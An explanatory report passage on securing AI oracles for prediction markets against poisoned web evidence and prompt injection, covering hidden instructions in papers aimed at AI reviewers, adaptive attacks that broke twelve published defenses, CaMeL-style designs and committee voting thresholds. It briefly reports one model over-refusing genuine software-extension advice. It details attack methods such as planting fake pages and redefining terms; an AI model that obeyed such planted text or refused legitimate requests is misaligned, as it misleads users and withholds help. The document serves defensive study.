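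For the same reason, reading more pages does not always help. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a test with 540 invented claims in which giving the models ten search results instead of three barely changed how often they accepted a claim. The simulated web held no earlier mention of the invented subjects, so the extra results contained little evidence against the claims. Extra texts had helped against PoisonedRAG because the database there contained genuine answers.

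When the correct answer to a bet is No because nothing happened, there may be no genuine page for the system to find. A local newspaper will report that two ports have signed an agreement, but it will seldom report that they went another week without signing one. It is therefore usually easier to plant evidence for a false Yes than for a false No, because evidence for a false No has to compete with reports of a real event.

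Thin coverage of a topic helps attackers who publish new pages but hinders those who add comments to existing ones, because they need a popular page to comment on. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack had almost no effect on questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, because the same user-written page rarely came up for different wordings of a question.

The claim also has to be believable. When the agents in that study had read the planted text, they named an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. This offers an oracle little protection, because people mostly bet on things that could plausibly happen.

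Money is a better safeguard, since obscure markets usually attract smaller bets, but the Myrnohrad market shows that there are exceptions.

### What the defenses cost in coverage

The simplest defense is a prompt that tells the model to scrutinize sources and cross-check claims. When Chen and colleagues added one, the attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. *SafeSearch* (2025), which covers 300 test cases, also reports that such reminders give limited protection.

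An operator can also filter the packet before the model reads it, or withhold the verdict when pages disagree. The table shows the effect of three such rules on the two packets in the example, under the generous assumption that the ranking puts every honest page above every planted one. The trusted-site list is assumed to include six of the nine outlets that covered the summit and neither of the two local newspapers.

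| Rule | Summit | Port agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9 honest, 1 planted | 2 honest, 8 planted |
| Keep the five best-ranked pages | 5 honest, 0 planted | 2 honest, 3 planted |
| Accept only trusted sites | 6 honest, 0 planted | Nothing left to read |
| Withhold the verdict if any page disagrees | No verdict | No verdict |

**Source ranking.** Reordering the pages within the packet does little good, since both Chen and Zhu found that rank hardly affects what the model accepts. Ranking helps when it pushes planted pages out of the packet. For the port agreement it cannot push them all out, because there are too few honest pages to fill five places. The operator could set a minimum score and leave the remaining places empty, but a small local newspaper may score no higher than an invented one.

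Attackers can also fake the signs of credibility. In Chen's tests, a single page made to look like an institution's work succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) describes a scale of fake pages, from a bare assertion to a page with ratings, certifications and user feedback. An operator would probably do better to judge a site by its age and record than by its appearance, although this would also penalize honest new outlets.

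**Trusted-site lists** give the strongest protection against newly created sites, but they also have the clearest drawback. Zhang and colleagues could block their attack by excluding user-written pages, which made up 17% to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved, but the reports got worse. An oracle limited to a short list of major news agencies could still settle the summit question, but it would find nothing about the port agreement and would have to escalate that question to human judges. If it instead treated the lack of reports as proof that nothing had happened, it would wrongly answer No whenever only the local press had covered a real agreement.

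A list of trusted sites also gives attackers a reason to get their claims onto those sites. Wikipedia would be an obvious candidate for many lists, but DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a similar process in which fringe outlets repeat a false story until it spreads into ordinary search results, at which point the list may no longer keep it out.

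**Contradiction checks** compare the pages with one another before the system issues a verdict. When Zhu and colleagues asked other models to verify the misleading material, those models consistently identified it as misleading, even though research agents had accepted it while writing their reports. A separate checking step may therefore catch things that a model misses during a longer task.

It is hard to decide what to do when pages conflict. If any disagreement stops the verdict, one planted page can block it, even for the summit, but under majority rule the attacker wins the port question by eight to two. Methods that divide the packet among several readers and count their answers have the same weakness as majority rule, since they rely on planted pages being a minority. If there is no honest coverage, the check will find no conflict.

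Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether sources are independent, for instance by following their citations back to a common origin. This would expose a review and a forum post that rely on the same fake authority, but it would be less effective against eight invented newspapers that never mention one another. It would also reduce the number of honest sources in the packet that count as independent, because genuine outlets often rewrite the same news agency report. The nine honest pages about the summit might count as only two or three independent accounts, and an operator who required four would have to send even that question to human judges.

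Models can also be too suspicious. Chen and colleagues asked models for advice on installing add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and gave them only genuine search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every fake page in the main test, gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw itself or a genuine way of extending it. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but when the researchers planted fake pages, it recommended the invented add-on every time. An oracle built on the more cautious model would probably resist more attacks, but it might also reject a real agreement that only two local newspapers had reported.

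## Hidden instructions aimed at AI judges and agents

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 papers in which researchers had hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most were in computer science (Crouse, 2025, *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*). All were preprints, posted online before formal review. The instructions were in white type on a white page or in tiny letters, so a human reader would miss them but a program extracting the text would not.

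A model that reviews papers does much the same job as an AI oracle, and in this case the person with the most to gain wrote the document it judged.

### The papers and the conferences' response

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden prompts on the preprint server arXiv by searching the web for stock phrases. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, including trivial weaknesses for the model to mention. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that Nature also counted 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. These counts are minimums, because a keyword search misses any wording the searcher didn't think of, and authors could have removed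 the text before posting a public version.

Nobody has shown that hidden text got any of these papers accepted. Lin cites experiments in which such text raised the average score a model gave from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own test, the text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. An oracle's operator might therefore gain some protection by asking for specifics, such as who signed an agreement and when, before asking for a verdict.

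The authors disagreed about the practice. The Decoder reports that a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called it unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. An author quoted in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) compared it to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a co-worker who steals food. Lin objects that someone setting a real trap would not need to ask for praise.

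The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the excuse too. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls hidden prompts scientific misconduct and compares them to bribes, which are wrong to offer even if reviewers are forbidden to take them. The organizers had found a handful of cases among papers already accepted for 2025. The conference was about a week away, so they let the acceptances stand but reported the authors to the ICML board. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, an author can now lose all their submissions over one hidden prompt, even if some co-authors didn't know about it.

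To detect reviewers who used language models against the rules, the organizers of ICML 2026 hid an instruction in every submission telling any model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. They identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and rejected 497 papers submitted by these reviewers.

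In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. That is a high rate for leading models, but the instruction only asked them to add a harmless phrase, which didn't conflict with the reviewer's request. Models might well resist more often if the instruction told them to change their verdict.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set a similar trap in 2026, and it misfired at least once. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how a reviewer, Sören Auer, noticed the hidden text after converting a paper to another file format. He assumed the authors had put it there and at first rejected the paper. An oracle could make the same mistake. If it discards every page that seems to contain an injection, an attacker can get an honest news report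 thrown out by posting an obvious injection in the comments under it.

### Why a model follows instructions in a document

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an AI oracle, the sequence contains the operator's instructions, the question and the evidence packet. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. Training makes the model give more weight to some parts than to others, but a sentence in the evidence can still affect its answer as an instruction would. Lin notes that hidden prompts work better when they imitate these markers.

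Databases once had a similar weakness, because an attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Engineers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data separately. They can't do quite the same for a language model, because it has to interpret the evidence to judge it, and it uses the same process to interpret its instructions.

An oracle also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A ministry's list of trade agreements might include an instruction to treat entries marked with an asterisk as provisional. The oracle needs to follow that instruction but ignore one on the same page telling AI systems to answer Yes.

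The attack became widely known in March 2023, when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a web page to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. The same year, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker can manipulate a model without communicating with it directly, by leaving instructions where an application will later fetch them. Job applicants soon tried the attack on résumé-screening software.

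In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to models used as judges. The judge had to pick the best of several answers to a question, and the attacker controlled one of them. An algorithm with access to the inner workings of an open model repeatedly adjusted a string of text added to that answer, keeping changes that made the judge more likely to choose it. The string was meant to make the attacker's answer win regardless of its position in the list or what the competing answers contained.

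AI judges are attractive targets because their output is so short. An attacker who wants an AI assistant to steal files may have to get it through several steps, but one who wants to win a bet only has to turn a judge's No into a Yes. The altered verdict also looks like any other, whereas an unexpected bank transfer might set off an alarm. However, other documents in the judge's packet may contradict the attacker's claim, an obstacle that many attacks on assistants don't face.

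### What AgentDojo measures

Most current tests involve agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a bank account to carry out tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test most often used, places an agent in a simulated office, bank, travel-booking service or workplace chat. It has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases.

Each security case pairs a harmless user request with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of unread emails and an attacker who wants the calendar sent to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a fixed program checks the simulated accounts to see whether data was sent out or money was transferred. The scores are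 more reliable because no other model has to judge the outcome.

AgentDojo also records how often the agent completes the user's task, since an agent could get a perfect security score by refusing to open any email.

An oracle's operator can learn only a limited amount from these results because the fixed checks test for actions. An agent that moved no money but gave its user a false summary could pass, and an oracle's verdict is much more like a summary than a transfer of money.

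A newer test, AgentDyn, corrects a different shortcoming. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it has longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and it includes helpful instructions from third parties. A defense that makes an agent ignore anything that looks like an instruction would therefore do badly at the tasks themselves.

### How often injections succeed on 2026 models

An injection success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The figures below count an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts worked. They come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security firm Gray Swan designed the test.

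| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, 15 of them would succeed at least once in

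1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%

of cases. The measured rate was 20.0%, probably because some test cases are much harder than others and repeated attempts at a hard one mostly fail. Even so, persistence multiplied the attacker's success rate by more than six.

The success rate of an attack also depends on the task. In February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, an attack on a coding task failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The source of the instructions matters too, because an oracle gets its evidence through tools and outside content. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 found low failure rates when attackers typed instructions straight into the chat and higher ones when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content, according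 to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. A true success rate of about 2% could still produce that result fairly easily, and Anthropic was testing its own product, which calls for some caution.

In late 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones.

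Differences this large should affect how an operator chooses a committee. Suppose those three models decided verdicts by a two-of-three vote, and an attacker had 15 attempts at each. If their failures were independent, the attacker would hijack at least two of them about 62% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Gemini alone. These are not estimates for a real oracle, because hijacking an agent isn't the same as changing a verdict. But a committee can be far easier to fool than its best member, so an operator who adds open models for variety or lower cost may make the verdict less secure.

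An attacker may be able to rehearse an attack on an oracle, even though each question settles only once. If the operator publishes the prompts and names the models so that traders can audit the verdicts, an attacker can build a copy of the system, test hundreds of versions of a page on it, and plant only the one that works. Random variation in the models' answers and differences in the search results would make the live attempt less certain than the rehearsal, but the success rate for a single untested attempt probably still understates the risk.

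### Results after attackers adapted

Security researchers call this kind of rehearsal an adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker knows or discovers how a defense works and keeps revising the text until it gets through. A static test uses a fixed list of old attacks, which a defense may have been built to stop.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised it. In one method, a model suggested changes and a program kept the most promising versions. Another trained the attacking model on its successes. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defenses by hand.

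Some of the defenses are mainly for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. The table gives the automated results for all 12 defenses.

| Approach | Defenses | Success rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
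| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted document. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search raised the rate above 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

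The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of cases that the human contestants also attempted, while the contestants collectively broke all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, let them see the confidence score for each attempt. They wanted to learn whether each defense could be broken, rather than what breaking it would cost. On a small market, a week of expensive computing might cost more than the attacker could win.

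The attack on Data Sentinel is the most relevant to oracles, because it changed a classification instead of triggering an action. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document. If the model fails to repeat the word, the system flags the document as containing an injection. The attackers got past this check and made the model classify texts as spam or not spam when its task was to classify their sentiment. They did this partly by redefining terms, which is hard to detect because the output still looks normal. In the same way, a planted page could offer an official-sounding definition under which a framework announcement counts as a signed trade deal.

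### Training models to rank instructions

One way to make a model resist hidden instructions is to train it to rank instructions by their source, as *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) proposes. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then text from web pages and tools. The model trains on examples in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and learns to disregard the lower one.

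StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train a model to resist instructions in the data it reads, belong to the same family of defenses. Nasr and colleagues found that the successful attacks were often disguised as instructions of the highest rank. The model had learned to prioritize higher-ranked instructions but could not reliably identify who had written the text.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which agents trained on more injection attacks became easier to hijack. The suggested reason is that a large collection of attacks may be mostly the same attack repeated.

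Newer models suggest that developers have nevertheless made progress. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model an attack success rate of 33.6% within ten attempts on a Gray Swan test, compared with 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. The two tests may differ, and the published rates don't separate the effects of training from those of other changes, but the gap is too large to dismiss. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier on Security similarly argues that it can't be prevented in general, but says that blocking it in specific cases is improving quickly.

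### Filtering the evidence

A filter inspects each document before the main model reads it and removes anything that looks like an attack. The simplest filters look for text that people can't see. Lin recommends extracting a document's text directly and comparing it with the text read from an image of the page. White type on a white background appears only in the directly extracted text. This check takes little computation, so an oracle could run it on every page, and it would have caught most of the papers of July 2025.

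To catch instructions in plain sight, an operator needs a detector, usually a smaller model trained to recognize injections. The successful attacks in Nasr's tests often looked like routine office notes and contained nothing openly hostile. A detector strict enough to stop them would also have stopped many harmless documents. An oracle using such a detector would lose honest evidence, which is already scarce for obscure questions.

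The researchers still consider detectors useful against careless attackers. A committee's operator could also run several different detectors, but combining them did not stop the adaptive attacks.

MELON instead watches what the agent does. It runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent uses its tools in the same way both times, since the document must then be driving the behavior. This makes sense for an agent that sends emails, but an injection that only turns a No into a Yes may involve no tools, so MELON would have nothing to compare.

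### Separating control from data

The most ambitious designs limit the damage a model can do if it obeys a malicious page. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed the best-known one, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted documents and extracts facts for the program, but it has no tools and cannot change the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a rule about how that data may be used.

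Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information and is meant to prevent injections with certainty rather than high probability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

For an agent, this is strong protection. Suppose a user asks for the total of his unpaid invoices, and one invoice contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. The program has no step for making a transfer, and nothing the second model reads can add one.

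Suppose an operator builds an oracle this way to decide whether China and Vietnam signed a trade deal before June. The first model writes a program that searches for reports, opens ten pages, asks the second model whether each one reports a signed deal, and counts the answers. A malicious page can't make the oracle skip the other nine, search for something else, or send the payout to another account. If the second model reads each page separately, a malicious page also can't affect how it reads the others.

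A hidden instruction in the page can still make the second model answer "yes" for that page, and so can a false report of a signing ceremony with no instruction. The software accepts the answer in either case, because "yes" is one of the allowed answers.

Restricting where data can come from doesn't solve the problem for an oracle. An agent's operator can prevent text from the open web from determining who receives a bank transfer. But an oracle has to use outside evidence to determine who gets paid, so the same rule would stop it from settling any question. Its operator could limit which sites count, which would reduce coverage as described earlier, but could not exclude outside text altogether.

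The CaMeL paper acknowledges this limit and does not claim to stop attacks that only change text, such as making an assistant summarize an email incorrectly. An oracle's verdict is that kind of text, and money depends on it. Some attacks on judges may not need a false statement, since *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that authors can game AI reviewers by revising only how a paper is presented.

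The separation is still worthwhile for an oracle that controls a wallet or can run code, because it limits the harm from a bad page to one wrong answer about that page. The effect of that answer depends on how the system combines it with the others.

### The question itself as a carrier

All of these defenses separate the request from the evidence, and they depend on the request being trustworthy. In an oracle, the request is the question that people are betting on. If an attacker can write part of that question, the defenses treat his text as trusted from the start.

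Some of the defenses would then help him. Prompt Sandwiching would repeat his instruction after the evidence. A model trained to rank instructions might place it above everything in the packet. In CaMeL, the first model would use his instruction to write the program, so nothing would guarantee that the program does what an honest operator wanted.

An operator can give each committee member different search results, so that a planted page reaches only some of them. But all members must answer the same question, so any instructions hidden in it reach the whole committee. Requiring four of five members to agree offers little protection if the attacker's words appear in all five prompts and work on different models.

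How easily an outsider can plant hidden instructions depends on the platform. If staff write every question, an outsider may only be able to influence a clarification, by persuading staff to adopt suggested wording. If anyone can create a market, an attacker can write the title and rules and buy the side they intend to win. Traders can read the rules, which discourages crude instructions, but a model may receive raw text containing characters or formatting that the site doesn't show.

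The attacker may not need to hide anything. A long set of rules can include a definition that seems harmless to traders but that most models will apply in the attacker's favor. It's hard to distinguish slanted drafting from injection, and a filter for hostile commands would probably miss such a clause.

An operator can make this much harder by building questions from a fixed form, with separate fields for the parties, event, deadline and source, and by limiting what each field may contain. A fixed template like Kota's isn't enough by itself, because an attacker could put an instruction into a field meant for a company's name. The operator should also have someone review the exact text the models will receive, freeze it before trading opens, and put any later clarification through the same review. These checks take staff time and rule out some of the unusual questions that people most like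 to bet on, but they are needed only once per question, whereas the evidence may change until the verdict.

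## Supra's and Chaos Labs' designs for committee thresholds

If one page can change a model's answer, an operator can use a committee so that no single model decides a payment. Two blockchain companies, Supra and Chaos Labs, have published such designs. Supra's design takes its voting rules from distributed computing, where engineers have worked out how many faulty machines a network can tolerate. Those rules give exact guarantees about machines that malfunction or violate the protocol, but a model misled by a forged news report does neither.

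### Supra's proposal

Supra Research's *Threshold AI Oracles* (2025) is a design paper that has no experiments and leaves many details open. It describes an oracle that runs only when a contract queries it, instead of publishing a constant stream of prices.

A group of nodes first checks whether a request is genuine and paid for. The system then divides the question among committees of AI agents, which work in parallel. Within a committee, validators check claims against structured data, adversarial simulators look for misinformation and other manipulation in the evidence, and contextual analysts assess things like economic indicators. A summarizer drafts the conclusion, and another agent can judge whether the arguments for it are coherent.

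The agents debate in ordinary language, perhaps taking turns. The summarizer, chosen at random or for its reputation, proposes an answer based on the debate, and the members vote to accept, reject or contest it. Acceptance might require a two-thirds vote. If the vote falls short, a different summarizer tries again, and if the deadlock persists, the question can go to a larger committee or to human reviewers.

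Random assignment to committees is meant to stop an attacker from knowing in advance whom to bribe. Agents also put up a deposit, which they can lose for false or incoherent answers. Supra Research suggests that anyone could challenge a verdict within a set period. A new committee would then reconsider the question, and a successful challenger would get a share of the forfeited deposits.

The verdict reaches the contract with a threshold signature. Each member holds a share of one signing key, and producing a signature requires the shares of any k members. The contract checks the signature against a single public key instead of verifying each member's vote.

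A valid signature proves that a quorum approved the verdict, but not which members were in it. Supra Research therefore suggests that agents also sign individually, so that the system can reward or punish them. Neither kind of signature proves that anyone ran a model, because whoever operates an agent presumably controls its share of the key and could sign any verdict. Cryptographic proofs of the computation could prove that, but Supra Research considers them too slow, since proving a demanding AI task typically takes several minutes.

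### Unanimity in Chaos Labs' Edge oracle

The system in Chaos Labs' *Edge AI Alpha Release* has a stricter voting rule. Its committee, which the company calls a council, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. For Wintermute's market on the 2024 US presidential election, every agent had to give the same answer with more than 95% confidence. If the council didn't meet that requirement, the system would run again until it did. The threshold could be different for other markets.

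Six agents handle the research in sequence. The first plans it, and the second fetches pages, prioritizing reputable sources. The third filters the pages for bias, the fourth writes a report, the fifth condenses it, and the sixth classifies the result. Chaos Labs does not make clear whether each council member goes through all six steps separately. If the members share one report, a false claim that survives the filter would reach all of them, and their agreement would show little more than that several models read the same summary the same way.

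The 95% requirement is weaker than it sounds. If three agents were each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be wrong together once in 8,000 cases. But the release does not explain how the system measures confidence, and a model that has read a convincing forgery may be very confident. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since models tend to get the same questions wrong.

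Running the system again until everyone agrees also weakens the unanimity rule. Suppose a planted page gives each of three agents a 30% chance of answering wrongly, independently in every run. In a single run, they all give the wrong answer 2.7% of the time and all give the right one 34.3% of the time. Otherwise there is no verdict. If the system keeps going until it has a verdict, that verdict is wrong in

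2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 34.3) ≈ 7.3%

of cases. This is still much better than a simple majority of three, which would be wrong 21.6% of the time. But if the page works on each agent 70% of the time, repetition raises the rate of wrong verdicts from 34.3% to 92.7%. An operator who wants the full benefit of unanimity should limit the number of runs and then escalate the question to human judges.

### What is in use

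Neither design has much of a public record. Wang (2024), in *Chaos Labs Unveils Multi-Agent System for Prediction Market Resolution*, reported Edge's release on 6 November 2024, the day after the election. The election had so much news coverage that the election market was a poor test of how the council would handle an obscure question. Chaos Labs has since announced other uses of the Edge name, such as adjusting risk settings on the lending platform Aave and checking the reserves behind a digital currency. It is unclear whether the AI council has settled any other market.

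Supra (2025) announced its oracle in May 2025 and said a public test version was coming soon. In a January 2026 update, Supra (2026) described the oracle as "in active testing" and already used by ToonSwap's prediction markets, but still listed its main network release as a future step. The company says the oracle can settle a question in tens of seconds. The update gives no error rates or trading volumes.

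Chainlink lists a 2026 hackathon prototype called Futurizer, in which three AI investigators using Gemini and DeepSeek research a question separately and the majority decides the verdict. At least two of the investigators must use the same model family, and those two form a majority. An attack that works reliably on that family could therefore decide the verdict.

Somnia, another blockchain network, offers developers two rules, described in its *(Advanced) Custom Consensus*. The default rule completes a request when enough validators return identical results. The alternative, called threshold consensus, completes it when enough validators have responded, whether or not they agree, and leaves the contract to combine the answers. If a developer assumed that "threshold" meant agreement, their contract could pay out on a split vote.

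The big markets have not let such committees decide outcomes. UMA's bot only ran alongside human proposers, and a16z crypto was still proposing language-model judges in January 2026.

### What the median guarantees

A member with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including the most harmful way. It may send false messages, send none, or send different messages to different members. Byzantine counting is a way to work out what the other members can still guarantee when at most f members have such faults.

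For numerical answers, Supra Research takes the median of 2f + 1 submitted values. At least f + 1 of them come from honest members, and the median is the value in position f + 1 when all are sorted. Suppose the median were higher than every honest value. Then the median and the f values above it would all have to come from faulty members. That makes f + 1 faulty members, one more than the limit allows. The same argument rules out a median below every honest value, so

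lowest honest value ≤ median ≤ highest honest value.

Suppose f = 2, three honest members report temperatures of 18.5, 18.8 and 19.0°C, and two faulty members report 40°C. The median is 19.0°C, which an honest member reported, while the average is 27.3°C. Supra's earlier work on price feeds, *DORA* (2023), gives this reason for preferring the median.

The guarantee requires all 2f + 1 values to arrive. In a committee of five, two faulty members could send no value. If the system waits for them, it may wait forever, and if it proceeds with the first three values it receives, two of those could be false. Supra's fallback procedure therefore assumes 3f + 1 nodes and uses the first 2f + 1 values to arrive. By that standard, a committee needs seven members rather than five to tolerate two faulty ones.

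A more serious problem arises when the numbers are only labels. Supra Research gives the example of a market on a trade agreement, with 1 for signed, 2 for delayed and 3 for canceled, and applies the median there too. Suppose three honest members vote 1, 1 and 3, and two faulty members vote 2 and 3. In order, the votes are

1, 1, 2, 3, 3,

and the median is 2. The oracle announces that the agreement was delayed, though no honest member chose that answer. The guarantee still holds on paper, because 2 lies between 1 and 3, but "delayed" is not a compromise between "signed" and "canceled" in the way that 18.8°C lies between 18.5 and 19.0°C.

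Changing the labels can change the winner. If 1 stood for delayed and 2 for signed, the same five votes would become 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and the median would be "signed". Whoever numbers the options can therefore affect the result without changing the evidence. The problem can also arise without faulty members. Under the original numbering, five honest members who split this way would produce "delayed" even though only one of them voted for it.

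The threshold signature would not catch the mistake, because validators in Supra Research's design recompute the median and approve the result if it matches, as it would here. Debate before the vote might lead the honest members to agree, but not reliably. The simple remedy is to count the votes for each option and require the winner to reach a threshold. With only two options, the median and the majority are always the same, so a Yes or No market is safe from this error.

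### Why f + 1 signatures are not enough

For answers in text, Supra Research requires only f + 1 members to agree. One of its examples is a dispute over whether a software developer delivered what the contract specified. Once f + 1 agents give compatible answers, the oracle triggers the contract to release or refund the payment.

At most f members are faulty, so at least one of any f + 1 signers must be honest. Supra used the same number for price feeds, but also required the f + 1 prices to lie within a small distance of one another. This works well for prices because if the honest member's price is close to the market price, the others can't be far off.

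A verdict has no such margin, because an honest member is only one that follows the rules, and such a member can still believe a forged document. The attacker therefore needs f corrupted members and one misled member. In a committee of five with f = 2, two members the attacker controls and one fooled by a planted page can together produce a valid signature on a false verdict.

Corrupted members are a realistic worry in an open network, where an attacker might put up a deposit and enter agents of his own. If one operator runs the whole committee, an outsider probably controls no members and has to mislead all of them through the evidence. In general, with c corrupted and m misled members, he can force a verdict when

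c + m ≥ k.

A low threshold also allows two contradictory verdicts. In the same committee of five, suppose one honest member has been fooled into voting Yes and the other two honest members correctly vote No. If the two corrupted members sign both verdicts, Yes has three signatures and No has four. Both meet the threshold of three, and the contract may act on whichever verdict it receives first.

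To prevent this, any two groups of k members must have at least one honest member in common, since an honest member signs only one verdict. Two groups of that size share at least 2k − n members, so 2k − n must be greater than f. The threshold must also be no higher than n − f, or the faulty members could block every verdict by staying silent. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f. The smallest such committee has 3f + 1 members and a threshold of 2f + 1, which is slightly more than two-thirds of the members. This is the classic reason for a two-thirds rule. If two of seven members are corrupted, the threshold is five, so the attacker has to mislead three of the five honest members instead of one.

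### The price of a high threshold

Raising the threshold further makes verdicts easier to block. A 4-of-5 committee returns a wrong verdict only if four members vote for it, but any two members can block a verdict. The table also shows the results with no attacker, assuming that each of five members answers a Yes or No question correctly 90% of the time and that their errors are independent.

| Threshold | Members needed for a wrong verdict | Members needed to block | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
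|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 91.9% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 59% | 0.001% | 41% |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four cuts wrong verdicts by a factor of almost 20, but leaves 81 questions in every thousand unanswered. Requiring unanimity leaves about 410 unanswered and prevents very few additional wrong verdicts. Real models share errors, so both the wrong verdicts and the unanswered questions would differ from these figures, and a higher threshold would probably help less.

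An attacker who wants to block a verdict can take advantage of the other members' honest mistakes. If he diverts one member of the 4-of-5 committee, the other four must all be right, which happens 66% of the time. Diverting one member therefore raises the share of questions without a verdict from 8% to about 34%.

The harm from a blocked verdict depends on what happens next. Edge runs the committee again, so one member that keeps dissenting could hold up a unanimous verdict indefinitely while the traders' money stays locked in the market. In Supra's design, the question can move to a larger committee or to people, so the attacker gains only a delay, unless he expects the next judges to favor him. A high threshold therefore suits an operator who has enough human judges to settle the questions the committee can't.

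An operator could require more votes for one answer than for another, such as five for Yes and four for No, because planting evidence that something happened is usually easier than hiding a real event. The operator would have to publish this rule before trading began, since it affects what each side of the bet is worth.

### When the honest members are the ones misled

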